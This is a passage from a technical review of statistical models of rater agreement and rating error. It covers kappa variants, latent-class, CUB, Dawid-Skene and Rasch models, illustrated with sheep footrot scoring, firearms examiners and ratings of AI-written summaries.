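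Honest mistakes can look the same as guesses here too, so even data that passed every check would not show that the raters were careless.

### What binarising costs

Recoding ratings as above or below a cut loses information. Suppose the raters with an accuracy of 0.6 give one response 3, 3 and 4, and another 1, 2 and 4. At cut 3, both sets become 0, 0 and 1, and the two-category model gives each response a 21% chance of being above the cut. With the original ratings, the chance is 9% for the first response and 44% for the second. The 4 is more believable in the second set because the 1 and the 2 cannot both be right, whereas the two matching 3s in the first set are unlikely to be luck.

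Miller found something similar in pilot simulations. His method recodes each X-ray rating as in the category of interest or not, then fits a latent-class model to pick out typical examples of that category. The results often improved when he added a second set of variables recording whether each rating fell in a neighbouring category.

The extreme cuts also leave few items on one side. In the five-point example, 100 items would include only 15 above cut 4 and 10 at or below cut 1, and real datasets can be more lopsided. In an earlier study of footrot in sheep, 85 of 100 animals had the lowest score, so only 15 were above the first cut, spread across four grades of disease. A dip or rise at the end of the plot may just be noise from such a small group.

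The estimates at different cuts are also not independent, because they come from the same ratings. In the five-point example, moving from cut 2 to cut 3 changes the code of the 3s only, and 74% of the ratings keep the same code. Four similar estimates are therefore much less reassuring than four similar results from separate studies. To account for this when comparing the estimates, an analyst can resample the items with replacement, refit the model at every cut, record the differences in a, and repeat this many times. In a small dataset, separate fits can also contradict each other, for example by giving a larger share of items above cut 3 than above cut 2. Fitting Schuster's model to all five categories at once avoids this and needs nine parameters instead of twelve.

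The last problem is that developers may choose a cut after seeing the results. If four independent estimates of the same accuracy each had a standard error of 0.04, the highest would exceed the true value by about 0.04 on average. The bias is smaller when the estimates are correlated, but it does not disappear. The choice matters more if raters make near misses, because it could then move the reported accuracy from 0.71 to 0.80 even with unlimited data. A developer who wants to know whether a response is good enough to publish should decide in advance what score that requires, use that cut, and still report the estimates for the others.

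### Models that keep the whole scale

Several models describe all the categories at once. They differ mainly in whether they treat a near miss as a random rating.

CUB models, whose name stands for a combination of a uniform and a binomial distribution, describe how a group of people answer one question on a K-point scale. A share w of the answers come from a binomial distribution, which peaks at one part of the scale and falls away on either side. The others are uniform:

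P(rating = r) = w × C(K − 1, r − 1) hʳ⁻¹(1 − h)ᴷ⁻ʳ + (1 − w) / K

Increasing the parameter h, which lies between 0 and 1, moves the peak up the scale. With K = 5, w = 0.6 and h = 0.7, the five categories receive 8%, 13%, 24%, 33% and 22% of answers. The uniform part is the same as even guessing, but the rest of the model, unlike the known-or-guessed account, allows a person to give a 3 when most people give a 4 without having answered at random.

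A CUB model fitted to one question does not use repeated ratings of the same item, so it can identify the random part only from the shape of the overall distribution. If a fifth of the population firmly held each of the five possible opinions, the model would estimate w as zero and treat every answer as uncertain. The guessing model has the advantage here because it uses the association between different people's ratings of the same item.

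*Hierarchical Marginal Models with Latent Uncertainty*, by Colombi, Giordano and colleagues, traces the uniform component to D'Elia and Piccolo (2005) and extends the idea to people who answer several questions. Each answer is either *aware*, meaning that it expresses the person's opinion, or *uncertain*. Uncertain answers are independent of all the others. Their distribution can be flat, peaked in the middle, or peaked at both ends, since some people choose the midpoint when unsure and others favour the extremes. Aware answers can be related to one another, and the model estimates how strongly.

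For two questions, the model adds up the probabilities of four cases, in which a person is aware on both questions, uncertain on both, aware on only the first, or aware on only the second. It also has a parameter for whether people tend to be uncertain on both questions at once. If an analyst used the same formulas for two raters scoring a set of items, this parameter would allow for items that both raters know or both guess, which the simple guessing model handled wrongly in the fourth row of the table above. Two aware raters could also give different scores, so a near miss would not have to count as a guess.

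This flexibility can leave the model with more parameters than any amount of data could determine. Two five-point questions give 25 possible pairs of answers and so 24 independent frequencies, but the unrestricted model has 27 parameters even if the analyst fixes the distribution of uncertain answers in advance. Colombi and colleagues therefore suggest restrictions, such as assuming that the association between aware answers is equally strong all along the scale, which reduces the number of parameters to 12. The estimated share of uncertain answers then depends partly on that assumption.

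Latent-class models can also omit the random component. Qing (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Latent Class Models with Ordinal Categorical Data*, gives each class a binomial distribution and develops a test for the number of classes needed to fit the data. The test subtracts the fitted values from the observed responses and checks whether the remainder has more structure than noise would. If it does, the analyst adds a class and repeats the test. This is useful for rating scales because raters given five categories may not be able to tell five kinds of item apart.

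The binomial form is restrictive, however. If a class averages 3 on a five-point scale, the model predicts that raters will give it a 3 only 37.5% of the time and one of the two extreme scores 12.5% of the time. Four raters would all give such a response a 3 only about once in fifty times, even if it were a clear case. *Ordinal Modeling* makes the related point that models assuming more structure than order, such as distances between categories, tend to be too rigid for ordinal data.

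Raykar and Yu, in *Annotation models for crowdsourced ordinal data*, also keep every category but assume that the true label has only two values. For example, a tumour is malignant or benign, and a radiologist's score from 1 to 5 expresses how likely malignancy seems. Their method estimates each rater's sensitivity and specificity at all the cuts together. "Malignant" means the same thing at every cut, whereas repeated binary fits redefine the true class each time. A 5 can therefore count as stronger evidence of malignancy than a 4, and the method does not penalise raters who give 5s only in obvious cases.

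Using three radiologists' scores for 75 breast lesions, the method classified 84% of the lesions correctly, compared with 62% for majority voting, although the 95% intervals (71–93% and 51–72%) overlap slightly. On ratings of how surprising news headlines were, the method ranked the headlines better than majority voting but classified fewer of them correctly (79% compared with 88%). The method suits scales with an underlying yes-or-no answer. It is harder to say what the two true classes would be for essay quality.

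### Located latent classes and the footrot study

The model that deals most directly with near misses is Uebersax's *located latent class model*. It places each class at a point on a continuous line, such as the severity of a disease. A rater perceives an item's position with some error and compares it with a series of personal thresholds, one for each cut. If class c is at position βc and rater r's threshold for cut i is τᵢᵣ, then

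P(rating above cut i) = 1 / (1 + exp[−1.7αᵣ(βc − τᵢᵣ)])

where αᵣ is higher for raters who perceive positions more precisely. The factor 1.7 makes the curve nearly the same as one based on normally distributed errors. An item just above a threshold often falls on the wrong side of it and an item far above rarely does, which is the pattern that upset the binary fits.

Foddai, Green and colleagues (2012) used the model in *Evaluating observer agreement of scoring systems for foot integrity and footrot lesions* to find out where observers disagree when scoring sheep's feet. The footrot scale runs from 0, a normal foot, through mild and more extensive inflammation between the toes, to 4, where the horn has separated as far as the hoof wall. Three observers with some experience had an hour's training, then scored 80 photographs shown for five seconds each, and scored them again in a different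 order two hours later. The next day they did the same with 80 video clips. They also scored damage to the soles and walls of 80 feet from an abattoir, on a scale from 0 to 3.

Weighted kappa for the photographs was 0.58 to 0.67 between pairs of observers and 0.78 to 0.91 between each observer's own two sessions. The simplest guessing model does not easily explain this gap. It assumes that an observer recognises some photographs by chance in each session and scores the rest at random, so one observer's two sessions should agree no better than two observers do. Memory could explain some of the gap, though Foddai and colleagues think this unlikely with 80 reordered pictures. Another possible explanation is that each observer reliably recognised a different set of photographs.

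The fitted thresholds point to another explanation. On the photographs, the observers' average thresholds were 0.32, 0.07 and −0.44, with standard errors of about 0.13, so the third observer gave higher scores for the same lesions. If a lesion were at position 0, each observer's cut were at their average threshold, and every observer had a precision of 1, the first observer would score the lesion above the cut 37% of the time and the third 68% of the time. A guessing model that treated the observers as interchangeable would count much of this difference as randomness.

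The observers also divided the scale differently. All three had similar thresholds at the healthy and severe ends, but the third used narrower ranges for score 1 ("limited mild" inflammation) and score 2 ("more extensive" inflammation). Foddai and colleagues tested these differences by checking whether two simpler models fit significantly worse. One gave all observers the same spacing between thresholds, and the other gave them identical thresholds. A trainer can use the results to identify which definitions to rewrite, which isn't possible with weighted kappa or a single estimate of accuracy.

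Some thresholds shifted within two hours. When the observers scored the hoof walls a second time, the first observer's average threshold rose from 0.54 to 1.09, and the third's fell from 0.44 to −0.50. Damage to the wall may be harder to judge because a normal hoof can look slightly misshapen. An estimate of one person's thresholds from a single session could therefore mislead an employer who used it to correct that person's later scores.

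The located model has no term for ratings made without looking at the item. If someone gives a 0 to an obviously rotten foot, the model can account for it only by lowering that rater's precision, which makes all of the rater's other scores seem less informative too. It therefore cannot estimate what share of ratings were random. An analyst who suspected both shifting thresholds and careless ratings would have to add a random component like the one in the CUB models, and would need enough ratings per item to distinguish occasional random scores from ordinary small errors.

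## The view that agreement coefficients are enough

Kappa can be computed from two raters' labels, which are not enough to fit the guessing model. Many researchers report only agreement coefficients, with good reason. Kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 do not require items to have a true class, so they can be used for film reviews as well as diagnoses. An analyst can calculate them without deciding how raters make mistakes. Many studies report them, so readers can compare a new result with earlier ones.

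Guides to labelling therefore concentrate on choosing the right coefficient. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends Cohen's kappa when two people label every item, and alpha when some ratings are missing, as often happens with crowdworkers. James also asks researchers to publish confidence intervals and to examine where raters disagree. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected coefficient. Caban and three language models coded the papers separately, with an alpha of 0.834. Caban picked the papers partly to illustrate known failings, so the share across the field may be lower, but a field that often omits these coefficients is unlikely to adopt latent-class models soon.

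### What kappa measures if some ratings are guesses

If the guessing model holds, kappa has an exact relationship to accuracy. Take two interchangeable raters, with t, a and p as before. The overall share of 1s is

c = at + (1 − a)p

The raters both say 1 more often than chance predicts, by an amount D = a²t(1 − t), and they both say 0 more often by the same amount. Observed agreement therefore exceeds chance agreement by 2D. Chance agreement is 1 − 2c(1 − c), so the most by which they could exceed it is 2c(1 − c). Dividing one by the other gives

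κ = a²t(1 − t) / [c(1 − c)]

This is also the ordinary correlation between the two raters' 1s and 0s.

If guesses follow the true prevalence (p = t), then c = t and the formula reduces to κ = a², so a kappa of 0.49 means an accuracy of 0.7. Kappa then equals Moss's knowledge coefficient for raters who know items independently.

The square root of kappa is a safe estimate of accuracy only if the share of responses that are good (p) equals the probability that a rater who is guessing says "good" (t). Suppose that 30% of responses are good, and that raters know the right label with probability 0.6 (their accuracy) and say "not good" whenever they are unsure. Kappa is then 0.51, and its square root overestimates accuracy at 0.72. *The meaning of kappa* likewise warns that naive use of kappa can make agreement beyond chance look much better than it is.

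### Rare classes

More often, critics complain that kappa is too low when one class is rare. Suppose two raters have an accuracy of 0.6, meaning that each knows the right label for 60% of items and tosses a coin for the rest. They agree on 68% of items whatever the prevalence, but kappa is 0.32 if 30% of the items are good and 0.10 if 5% are.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a real example in which examiners marked 60 eyes "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 53 eyes (88%), but kappa was 0.18 because 52 of the 53 agreements were "yes". The paper also gives an altered version of the data, with 27 "yes" agreements and 26 "no" agreements, for which kappa is 0.77.

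Kappa's defenders reply that a low value here is a correct warning. At least one examiner said "no" for eight of the eyes, but both said it for only one. A breeder who wants to know which animals to exclude can hardly rely on those judgements. The coin-tossing raters pose the same problem. When 30% of responses are good, a single rating of "good" is right 63% of the time. When 5% are good, it is right 17% of the time, because most "good" ratings are then guesses about bad responses. The raters are equally accurate in both cases, but their labels are much less useful for finding good responses in the second.

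This is a reasonable defence of kappa as a description of one batch of labels. It does not help to compare raters who worked on different batches, which was one reason for using a standard coefficient. A kappa of 0.8 requires an accuracy of 0.89 if guesses follow prevalence, but 0.98 if raters guess by tossing coins and 5% of items are good. James mentions a proposal to replace universal cut-offs with benchmarks based on repeating the labelling, which would at least compare ratings of similar material.

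An easy improvement is to report agreement separately for each category. Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested this, and Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*. For each category, the analyst divides the number of ratings on which the examiners agreed by the total number of ratings in that category. For the eyes, this gives 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no".

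### What each coefficient assumes about guessing

Most of the alternatives keep kappa's form, (O − E) / (1 − E), and change only the chance agreement E. If two raters match with probability E on every item they don't both know, the formula gives the share of items they do both know. Choosing E therefore means making an assumption, stated or not, about how raters guess.

With two categories, the Brennan–Prediger coefficient assumes p = 0.5, and kappa assumes p = t. Unlike kappa, Scott's pi pools the two raters' totals before calculating E, and alpha does the same with a correction for small samples. Kappa, pi and alpha are nearly identical when the dataset is large and the raters' totals are similar.

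Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi differ when one rater is more generous. In the earlier table of 100 responses, the raters disagreed on 20, ten in each direction, and kappa was 0.52. If rater 1 had said "good" and rater 2 had not in all 20 disagreements, kappa would rise to 0.55, even though the raters would now differ systematically. Scott's pi would remain at 0.52. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that, for the same observed agreement, kappa is lower for raters with similar totals than for raters whose totals differ.

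AC1 comes from a model that Westover, Westover and Westover (2024) call "occasional guessing" in *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*. The model is Grove's textbook-case argument, with raters guessing by coin toss on the hard cases. Gwet estimates the share of hard cases as 4c(1 − c), which is 1 when the ratings split evenly and close to 0 when nearly all are the same. Raters agree by luck on half the hard cases, so E = 2c(1 − c).

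AC1 estimates difficulty from the totals, which is unreliable because easy cases can split evenly too. Suppose 40% of cases are hard and raters toss coins on them, so that lucky agreement is 0.20. AC1 estimates it as 0.32 if all the easy cases are negative and 0.50 if half are positive. Westover and colleagues state that this error does not depend on the mix of easy cases, but their formula for E, the estimate of lucky agreement, shows that it does. They propose using the observed disagreement rate as E instead. If raters toss coins on hard cases, they disagree on those cases as often as they agree, so the disagreement rate can be used to estimate lucky agreement.

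The following table shows three of these coefficients for pairs of raters. Each rater has an accuracy of 0.6 and knows items independently of the other, so the share of items that both know is 0.36 in every row.

| Share good (t) | Guesses that are "good" (p) | Observed agreement | Kappa | Brennan–Prediger | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
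| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

AC1 moves in the opposite direction from kappa as good responses become rarer. In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke object to swapping one for the other on similar grounds, because the two coefficients compare observed agreement with quite different things. The AC1 of 0.93 in the last row would reassure most readers, although 40% of the ratings are guesses.

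Moss recommends reporting kappa and the Brennan–Prediger coefficient together. One of the two is right in each row of the table, and a large gap between them shows that the answer depends on how people guess. However, the true value does not always lie between them. For example, it falls outside that range for the raters who say "not good" whenever they are unsure, when 30% of responses are good. Kappa is then 0.51 and the Brennan–Prediger coefficient is 0.71.

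Some critics would drop the correction for chance. *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 experiment that tested seven indices on 384 coding sessions with known true reliability. Plain percentage agreement accounted for 84% of the variation in true reliability, compared with 31% for kappa, alpha and Scott's pi. Those three were almost as closely related to how evenly the categories were used as to true reliability, even though evenness had no effect on true reliability.

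This resembles the first two rows of the table, where observed agreement stays at 0.68 and kappa falls for reasons unrelated to the raters. But in the last two rows, observed agreement rises from 0.73 to 0.94 with no change in accuracy. The experiment is good evidence against using kappa when coders guess as its participants did, but much weaker evidence against using it when raters choose the most common label by default. Raters can easily fall into that habit when the label is correct for most items.

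### The firearms examiners

The interpretation of kappa had practical importance in a study of forensic firearms examiners, whose testimony can help convict people. The Ames Laboratory ran the study for the FBI, and Dorfman and Valliant (2022) re-analysed it in *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study*. Examiners received up to six mailings, each with 15 sets of bullets and 15 of cartridge cases. Each set had two items fired from one gun and a third from either the same gun or another of the same model. Examiners could answer identification (same gun), elimination (different gun), one of three grades of inconclusive, or unsuitable. The laboratory later re-sent some packets, without saying so, to the same examiner or a different one. Of the 173 examiners who completed the first mailing, 105 stayed long enough to be included in the analysis of consistency.

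Examiners repeated their own conclusion 79.0% of the time for bullets from the same gun and 64.7% of the time for bullets from different guns. The second figure rises to 83.6% if the three inconclusive grades count as one. Two different examiners reached the same conclusion on 67.8% of same-gun sets and 30.9% of different-gun sets.

The original report nevertheless said that examiners "score high in repeatability", because their observed agreement generally exceeded chance agreement. Dorfman and Valliant reply that this shows only that kappa is above zero, a finding Cohen himself called trivial. They suggest that evidence used in criminal trials should have a kappa of at least 0.8, and find that very few examiners reach that level.

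Their objection to the original argument is sound, but the kappa values are hard to interpret. When they pool all examiners' answers on nonmatching bullets, chance agreement is 28.0%, which implies a kappa of 0.51. When the original report calculated agreement separately for each examiner, observed agreement averaged 63.4% and chance agreement 55.8%, which imply a kappa of only about 0.17. The two values probably differ because examiners have different habits. Some laboratories, for example, restrict when an examiner may declare an elimination. If one examiner always answers "inconclusive" and another always answers "elimination", the pooled data make both look perfectly consistent, although neither distinguishes one set from another.

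Calculating kappa for nonmatching sets alone also creates a problem. If the true class is "different gun", every set in this group belongs to it, so t(1 − t) = 0 and kappa is zero under the guessing model, however accurate the examiners are. An examiner who is right 95% of the time, independently on each occasion, would be right both times on about 90% of these sets and still have a kappa of zero. A standard of 0.8 makes sense only if the right answer varies within the group, for instance because "inconclusive" is correct for poorly marked bullets. The plain disagreement rates are better evidence for Dorfman and Valliant's conclusion, as are the 16 matching sets that an examiner called an identification on one occasion and an elimination on the other.

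### Whether kappa equals a or a²

To explain why they want a kappa of 0.8, Dorfman and Valliant imagine people watching a series of coloured flashes twice. One observer sees every colour. Another sees none, but knows that 10% of the flashes are blue, 50% red and 40% green, and guesses in those proportions. This person matches their own earlier answers 0.1² + 0.5² + 0.4² = 42% of the time. A third sees clearly except when the light is dim, which happens on 20% of flashes, and guesses on those. The same flashes are dim both times, so the third observer's agreement is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.884, and

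κ = (0.884 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.8

In this model kappa equals a, the share of flashes seen clearly, which is 0.8 here. The earlier formula would give 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because it assumes that the observer's misses on the two occasions are independent. A kappa of 0.49 could therefore mean an accuracy of 0.49 if raters know the same items, or 0.70 if the items each rater knows are independent of the other's.

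Most tasks probably lie in between. If items differ in difficulty and guesses follow prevalence, kappa equals a² plus the variance across items in the probability that a rater knows the answer. For example, if raters know the answer with probability 0.9 on half the items and 0.5 on the other half, average accuracy a is 0.7 and the variance is 0.04, so kappa is 0.53. If they always knew the answer on 70% of the items and never on the rest, kappa would be 0.70 with the same average accuracy. Data from only two raters are not enough to tell which is the case.

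On nonmatching bullets, two examiners agree less than half as often as one examiner agrees with themselves. Shared difficulty is plausible for firearms, since a bullet with few marks will still have few marks when it is examined again, but if it were the whole explanation, the two rates would be equal. Like the observers who scored sheep's feet, the examiners seem to differ in where they draw the lines between categories, and a single kappa cannot separate this from guessing.

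### Partial credit on ordinal scales

Caban considers plain kappa a mistake for ordinal ratings and recommends weighted kappa or ordinal alpha. On a five-point scale, linear weights give 75% credit when two raters differ by one point, 50% for two points and 25% for three. Quadratic weights give 94%, 75% and 44%. AC2 adds weights to AC1 in a similar way. For more than two raters, *Analysis of the Weighted Kappa and Its Maximum with Markov Moves* describes a version of weighted kappa that averages the weighted observed and expected agreement over all pairs of raters.

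The choice of weights can matter more than any difference between raters. The table below compares two kinds of rater from the earlier five-point example. Raters in the first row independently recognise 60% of items and guess evenly among the five categories on the rest. Raters in the second row never guess, but they miss by one category up to 40% of the time.

| | Plain kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
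|---|---|---|---|
| Known or guessed | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Near misses | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Plain kappa is nearly the same for the two groups. Quadratic kappa is much higher for the second, which is reasonable if confusing a 3 with a 4 does little harm. Moss proves that when all raters' guesses follow the distribution of the true classes, every choice of weights gives the same kappa. A large rise from plain to quadratic kappa therefore suggests that errors cluster near the right answer, and an analyst can see this rise with only two raters.

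Linear weighted kappa is also an average of the kappas at the separate cut-points, with more weight on cuts that divide the ratings more evenly. The average can be high even when agreement is poor at the cut that matters. If a developer publishes every response that scores 4 or more, confusing a 3 with a 4 changes the decision and confusing a 4 with a 5 does not, but linear weighted kappa gives both errors the same credit.

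Ordinal alpha doesn't assume that the categories are equally spaced. It instead assumes that the distance between two categories depends on how many ratings fall in and between them, and it squares that distance. Suppose that out of 100 ratings, 5 are 1s, 5 are 2s, 10 are 3s, 40 are 4s and 40 are 5s. The distance from 1 to 2 is then 5, and from 4 to 5 it is 40, so a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts 64 times as much as one between 1 and 2. That may suit a project that needs to rank good responses, but it doesn't suit one that is trying to catch the very worst, because disagreements between the lowest ratings get very little weight.

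## The view that rating errors have structure

Weighted kappa gives raters partial credit for near misses, but it does not show who tends to miss or in which direction. Many researchers think that most rating errors follow patterns that a model should describe. Severe raters score everything low, some raters avoid the ends of the scale, and most confuse neighbouring categories more often than distant ones. Some items are hard for everyone. The guessing model treats all these errors as random draws, which could lead an employer to choose the wrong remedy. An employer can retrain a severe rater or add half a point to that rater's scores, but can only discard random ratings or outvote them with other ratings.

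### A table for each rater

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known model of patterned errors in 1979. It gives each rater a table with one row for each true class and one column for each category the rater might report. The entry in row 4, column 3 is the probability that this rater gives a 3 to an item whose true class is 4. If πₖ is the share of items in class k, and θⱼ(k, y) is the probability that rater j reports y for an item in class k, then the probability of one item's ratings is

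P(y₁, …, y_J) = Σₖ πₖ × θ₁(k, y₁) × … × θ_J(k, y_J)

Multiplying the raters' probabilities assumes conditional independence, as the guessing model does.

The guessing model is a special case in which each entry is the probability that the rater guesses that category, plus the accuracy a if the category is the true one. All the wrong entries in a column are therefore equal, so a rater is as likely to give a 4 to a terrible response as to an average one. The correct entry exceeds the wrong ones by a in every column.

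On a five-point scale, each row of a Dawid-Skene table has four free probabilities, because the five must add up to one. The model therefore has 20 parameters per rater, plus four for the class shares. A guessing model has only five parameters per rater, one for accuracy and four for the guessing probabilities.

| Model for a five-point scale | Three raters | Ten raters |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene, a separate table for each rater | 64 | 204 |
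| Guessing model, separate accuracy and guesses for each rater | 19 | 54 |
| Dawid-Skene, one table for all raters | 24 | 24 |
| Guessing model, one accuracy and one set of guesses for all raters | 9 | 9 |

Dawid and Skene's example used anaesthetists' ratings of the health of 45 patients before surgery, on a four-point scale. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, refitted the model and found that the most common errors were typically one point away from the true class. They also fitted a restricted version in which all wrong ratings are equally likely for each true class, as they would be if raters guessed evenly. They then tested how well each version predicted a patient's ratings from the other patients' ratings. The full model scored −234.0 and the restricted one −245.7 (higher is better), a difference of 11.7 with a standard error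 of 3.2. Their text states a preference for the restricted model, but the full model has the better score. This is evidence against even guessing, but not against raters guessing some categories more often than others.

### Noisy perception and personal thresholds

A Dawid-Skene table records a rater's errors but doesn't explain them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint signals, explains them in the same way as Uebersax's located model of the sheep scores. In both, a rater perceives an item's position on a continuum with some random error, then compares this perceived position with personal thresholds.

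For example, suppose the five true classes are at positions 1 to 5 and perception errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. A neutral rater has thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. A severe rater's thresholds are half a point higher. A third rater avoids extremes, with outer thresholds at 0.5 and 5.5. The table shows how often these three raters would give each score to an item whose true class is 4, compared with a rater who recognises 60% of items and guesses evenly on the rest.

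| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows or guesses | 8% | 8% | 8% | 68% | 8% |
| Noisy perception, neutral | 0% | 0% | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| Noisy perception, severe | 0% | 2% | 48% | 48% | 2% |
| Noisy perception, avoids extremes | 0% | 0% | 16% | 84% | 0% |

The guesser and the neutral rater are right about this item equally often, but their errors are very different. Two guessers would differ by three or more points on it 13% of the time, and two neutral raters less than 0.1% of the time. The rater who avoids extremes seems the best of the four, but would rate 84% of items whose true class is 5 as a 4.

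Thresholds also affect the accuracy estimated from yes-or-no judgements under the guessing model. Suppose two dentists perceive tooth decay equally well, with decayed and healthy teeth two standard deviations apart. One sets the threshold halfway between them and labels 84% of decayed teeth and 16% of healthy teeth as decayed. The other worries about missing decay and sets the threshold one standard deviation lower, which raises the figures to 98% and 50%. Under the guessing model, the first dentist's accuracy is 0.68 and the second's is 0.48, even though they see equally well. In that model, the second dentist knows less and says "decayed" in 96% of guesses. With only two categories, this explanation and the lower threshold both fit the ratings perfectly.

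Real dentists differ in this way. In dental X-rays that Pullin and colleagues analysed, four of the five dentists were better at recognising healthy teeth than decayed ones, and the fifth was much better at recognising decay.

Item response models, which come from educational testing, add the difficulty of the item. In the simplest version, a rater with ability α judges an item of difficulty β correctly with probability

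P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α − β))

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item of difficulty 0, 50% of the time at difficulty 2, and 12% of the time at difficulty 4. Very hard items in this model therefore mislead most raters. Some versions of the item response approach also account for guessing by adding a minimum probability of being right by luck.

### Six models on four datasets

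Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, tested how much these refinements help. In three of their datasets, crowdworkers gave ten labels to each item. The tasks were choosing the meaning of a word (177 items), judging whether one sentence implied another (800 items), and putting events in order (462 items). The fourth dataset came from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which 294 players gave 43,161 labels to 5,892 phrases. Players said whether a phrase introduced something new, referred back to something, described a property, or referred to nothing.

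One of the six models treats all raters as identical, and another is the standard Dawid-Skene model. MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is in effect the guessing model, with a separate accuracy and guessing habit for each rater. A hierarchical Dawid-Skene model pulls each rater's table towards the average table, especially for raters with few labels. The last two models include item difficulty, but only one of them also includes rater differences. The results table compares the labels inferred by each model, and those from a majority vote, with reference labels. The F-score is high when a method finds most of the items in a class and includes few others. This version counts all four classes equally, however rare.

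| Method | Sentence implication: share correct | Game: share correct | Game: F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Identical raters | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| MACE | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Hierarchical Dawid-Skene | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Difficulty only | 0.89 | – | – |
| Difficulty and rater differences | 0.93 | – | – |

The game had too few labels per phrase to fit the difficulty models. On the other two datasets the methods did about equally well.

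The results are good evidence that raters differ, but weaker evidence on whether their errors are patterned. The Dawid-Skene and guessing models are nearly equivalent with two categories, so similar scores on sentence implication were expected. Event ordering also had two categories, and the crowdworkers who chose word meanings were over 95% accurate, which left few errors to study. Only the game data could distinguish the two models, and Dawid-Skene did better there, mainly on the F-score. Some of its lead may come from something other than patterned errors: MACE assumed that the four classes were equally common, when in fact phrases that introduce something new are far more common than the rest.

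A guessing model can underestimate how often a rater makes a particular mistake. According to the Dawid-Skene table, one reliable player labelled 21% of property phrases as new, which is understandable because a phrase like "a policeman" can be either. MACE estimated that the same player had an accuracy of 0.92 and chose "new" for 52% of guesses, which implies that the player makes this mistake only 0.08 × 0.52, or about 4%, of the time. The two models gave consistent results for a player who had confessed to spamming. In the Dawid-Skene table, this player answered "new" in at least 92% of cases whatever the true class, and MACE estimated an accuracy of zero.

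### Difficult X-rays and sentences

*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* tests more directly whether items differ in difficulty. Its 18 models differ in whether they include rater differences, separate accuracies for the two classes, item difficulty, and two other item properties. One dataset contains ratings of about 4,000 dental X-rays, each rated by the same five dentists. The other contains nearly 200 crowdworkers' judgements of whether one sentence implied another. All the ratings were yes or no, and the models did not allow for raters who do worse than random, so Dawid-Skene was again equivalent to a guessing model with separate parameters for each rater.

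The test used two criteria. For the first, the researchers simulated new ratings from each fitted model and compared the number of "yes" votes per item with the real number. A p-value close to zero means that the simulations rarely resembled the data. The second was a score for predicting ratings that the model had not seen, where a score closer to zero is better. Four of the models illustrate the results:

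| Model | X-rays: p-value | X-rays: prediction | Sentences: p-value | Sentences: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene | < 0.001 | −8,750 | 0.002 | −5,084 |
| Dawid-Skene with difficulty | 0.218 | −8,699 | 0.006 | −5,097 |
| Difficulty, one ability per rater for both classes | < 0.001 | −8,211 | < 0.001 | −5,564 |
| Difficulty only, identical raters | < 0.001 | −9,773 | < 0.001 | −4,738 |

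On the X-rays, the Dawid-Skene model predicted too many split votes and too little agreement, and adding item difficulty improved both predictions. The guessing model's assumption that raters recognise items independently of one another therefore fails here. However, the dentists may still have guessed sometimes, because Grove's textbook cases would also produce the extra agreement.

The rest of the table is harder to interpret. The third model predicted the X-ray ratings much better than either Dawid-Skene version but failed the simulation check. On the sentences, adding difficulty to Dawid-Skene made its predictions slightly worse, and no model matched the votes well. The model that treats raters as identical predicted the sentence ratings best, yet a similar model predicted worst when Paun and colleagues tested six models on sentence judgements from the same 2008 collection. The case for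 including difficulty is therefore fairly strong for the X-rays but still unsettled for the sentences.

### Severe raters and the ranking of summaries

Severity could matter when developers use human scores to compare AI systems. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) re-analysed 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for its research on summarising news articles. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 articles for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers, and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

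The re-analysis used a *many-facet Rasch model*, an item response model for ordinal scales. It compares the probability Pₖ of category k with the probability of the category just below:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, δ is how demanding the criterion is, ρ is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the rater's threshold for category k. Suppose a neutral rater is equally likely to give a summary 5 or 6. A rater with a severity of 1 who gives one of those two scores would choose 6 only 27% of the time. A rater with widely spaced thresholds stays near the middle of the scale.

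Most raters had severities near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale. The correction changed the ranking of the systems. By average score, the best language model was T5, which had learned from example summaries, and a model trained with human feedback came third. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human writers. Rater 10 was one of the raters who had scored the model that now ranked first.

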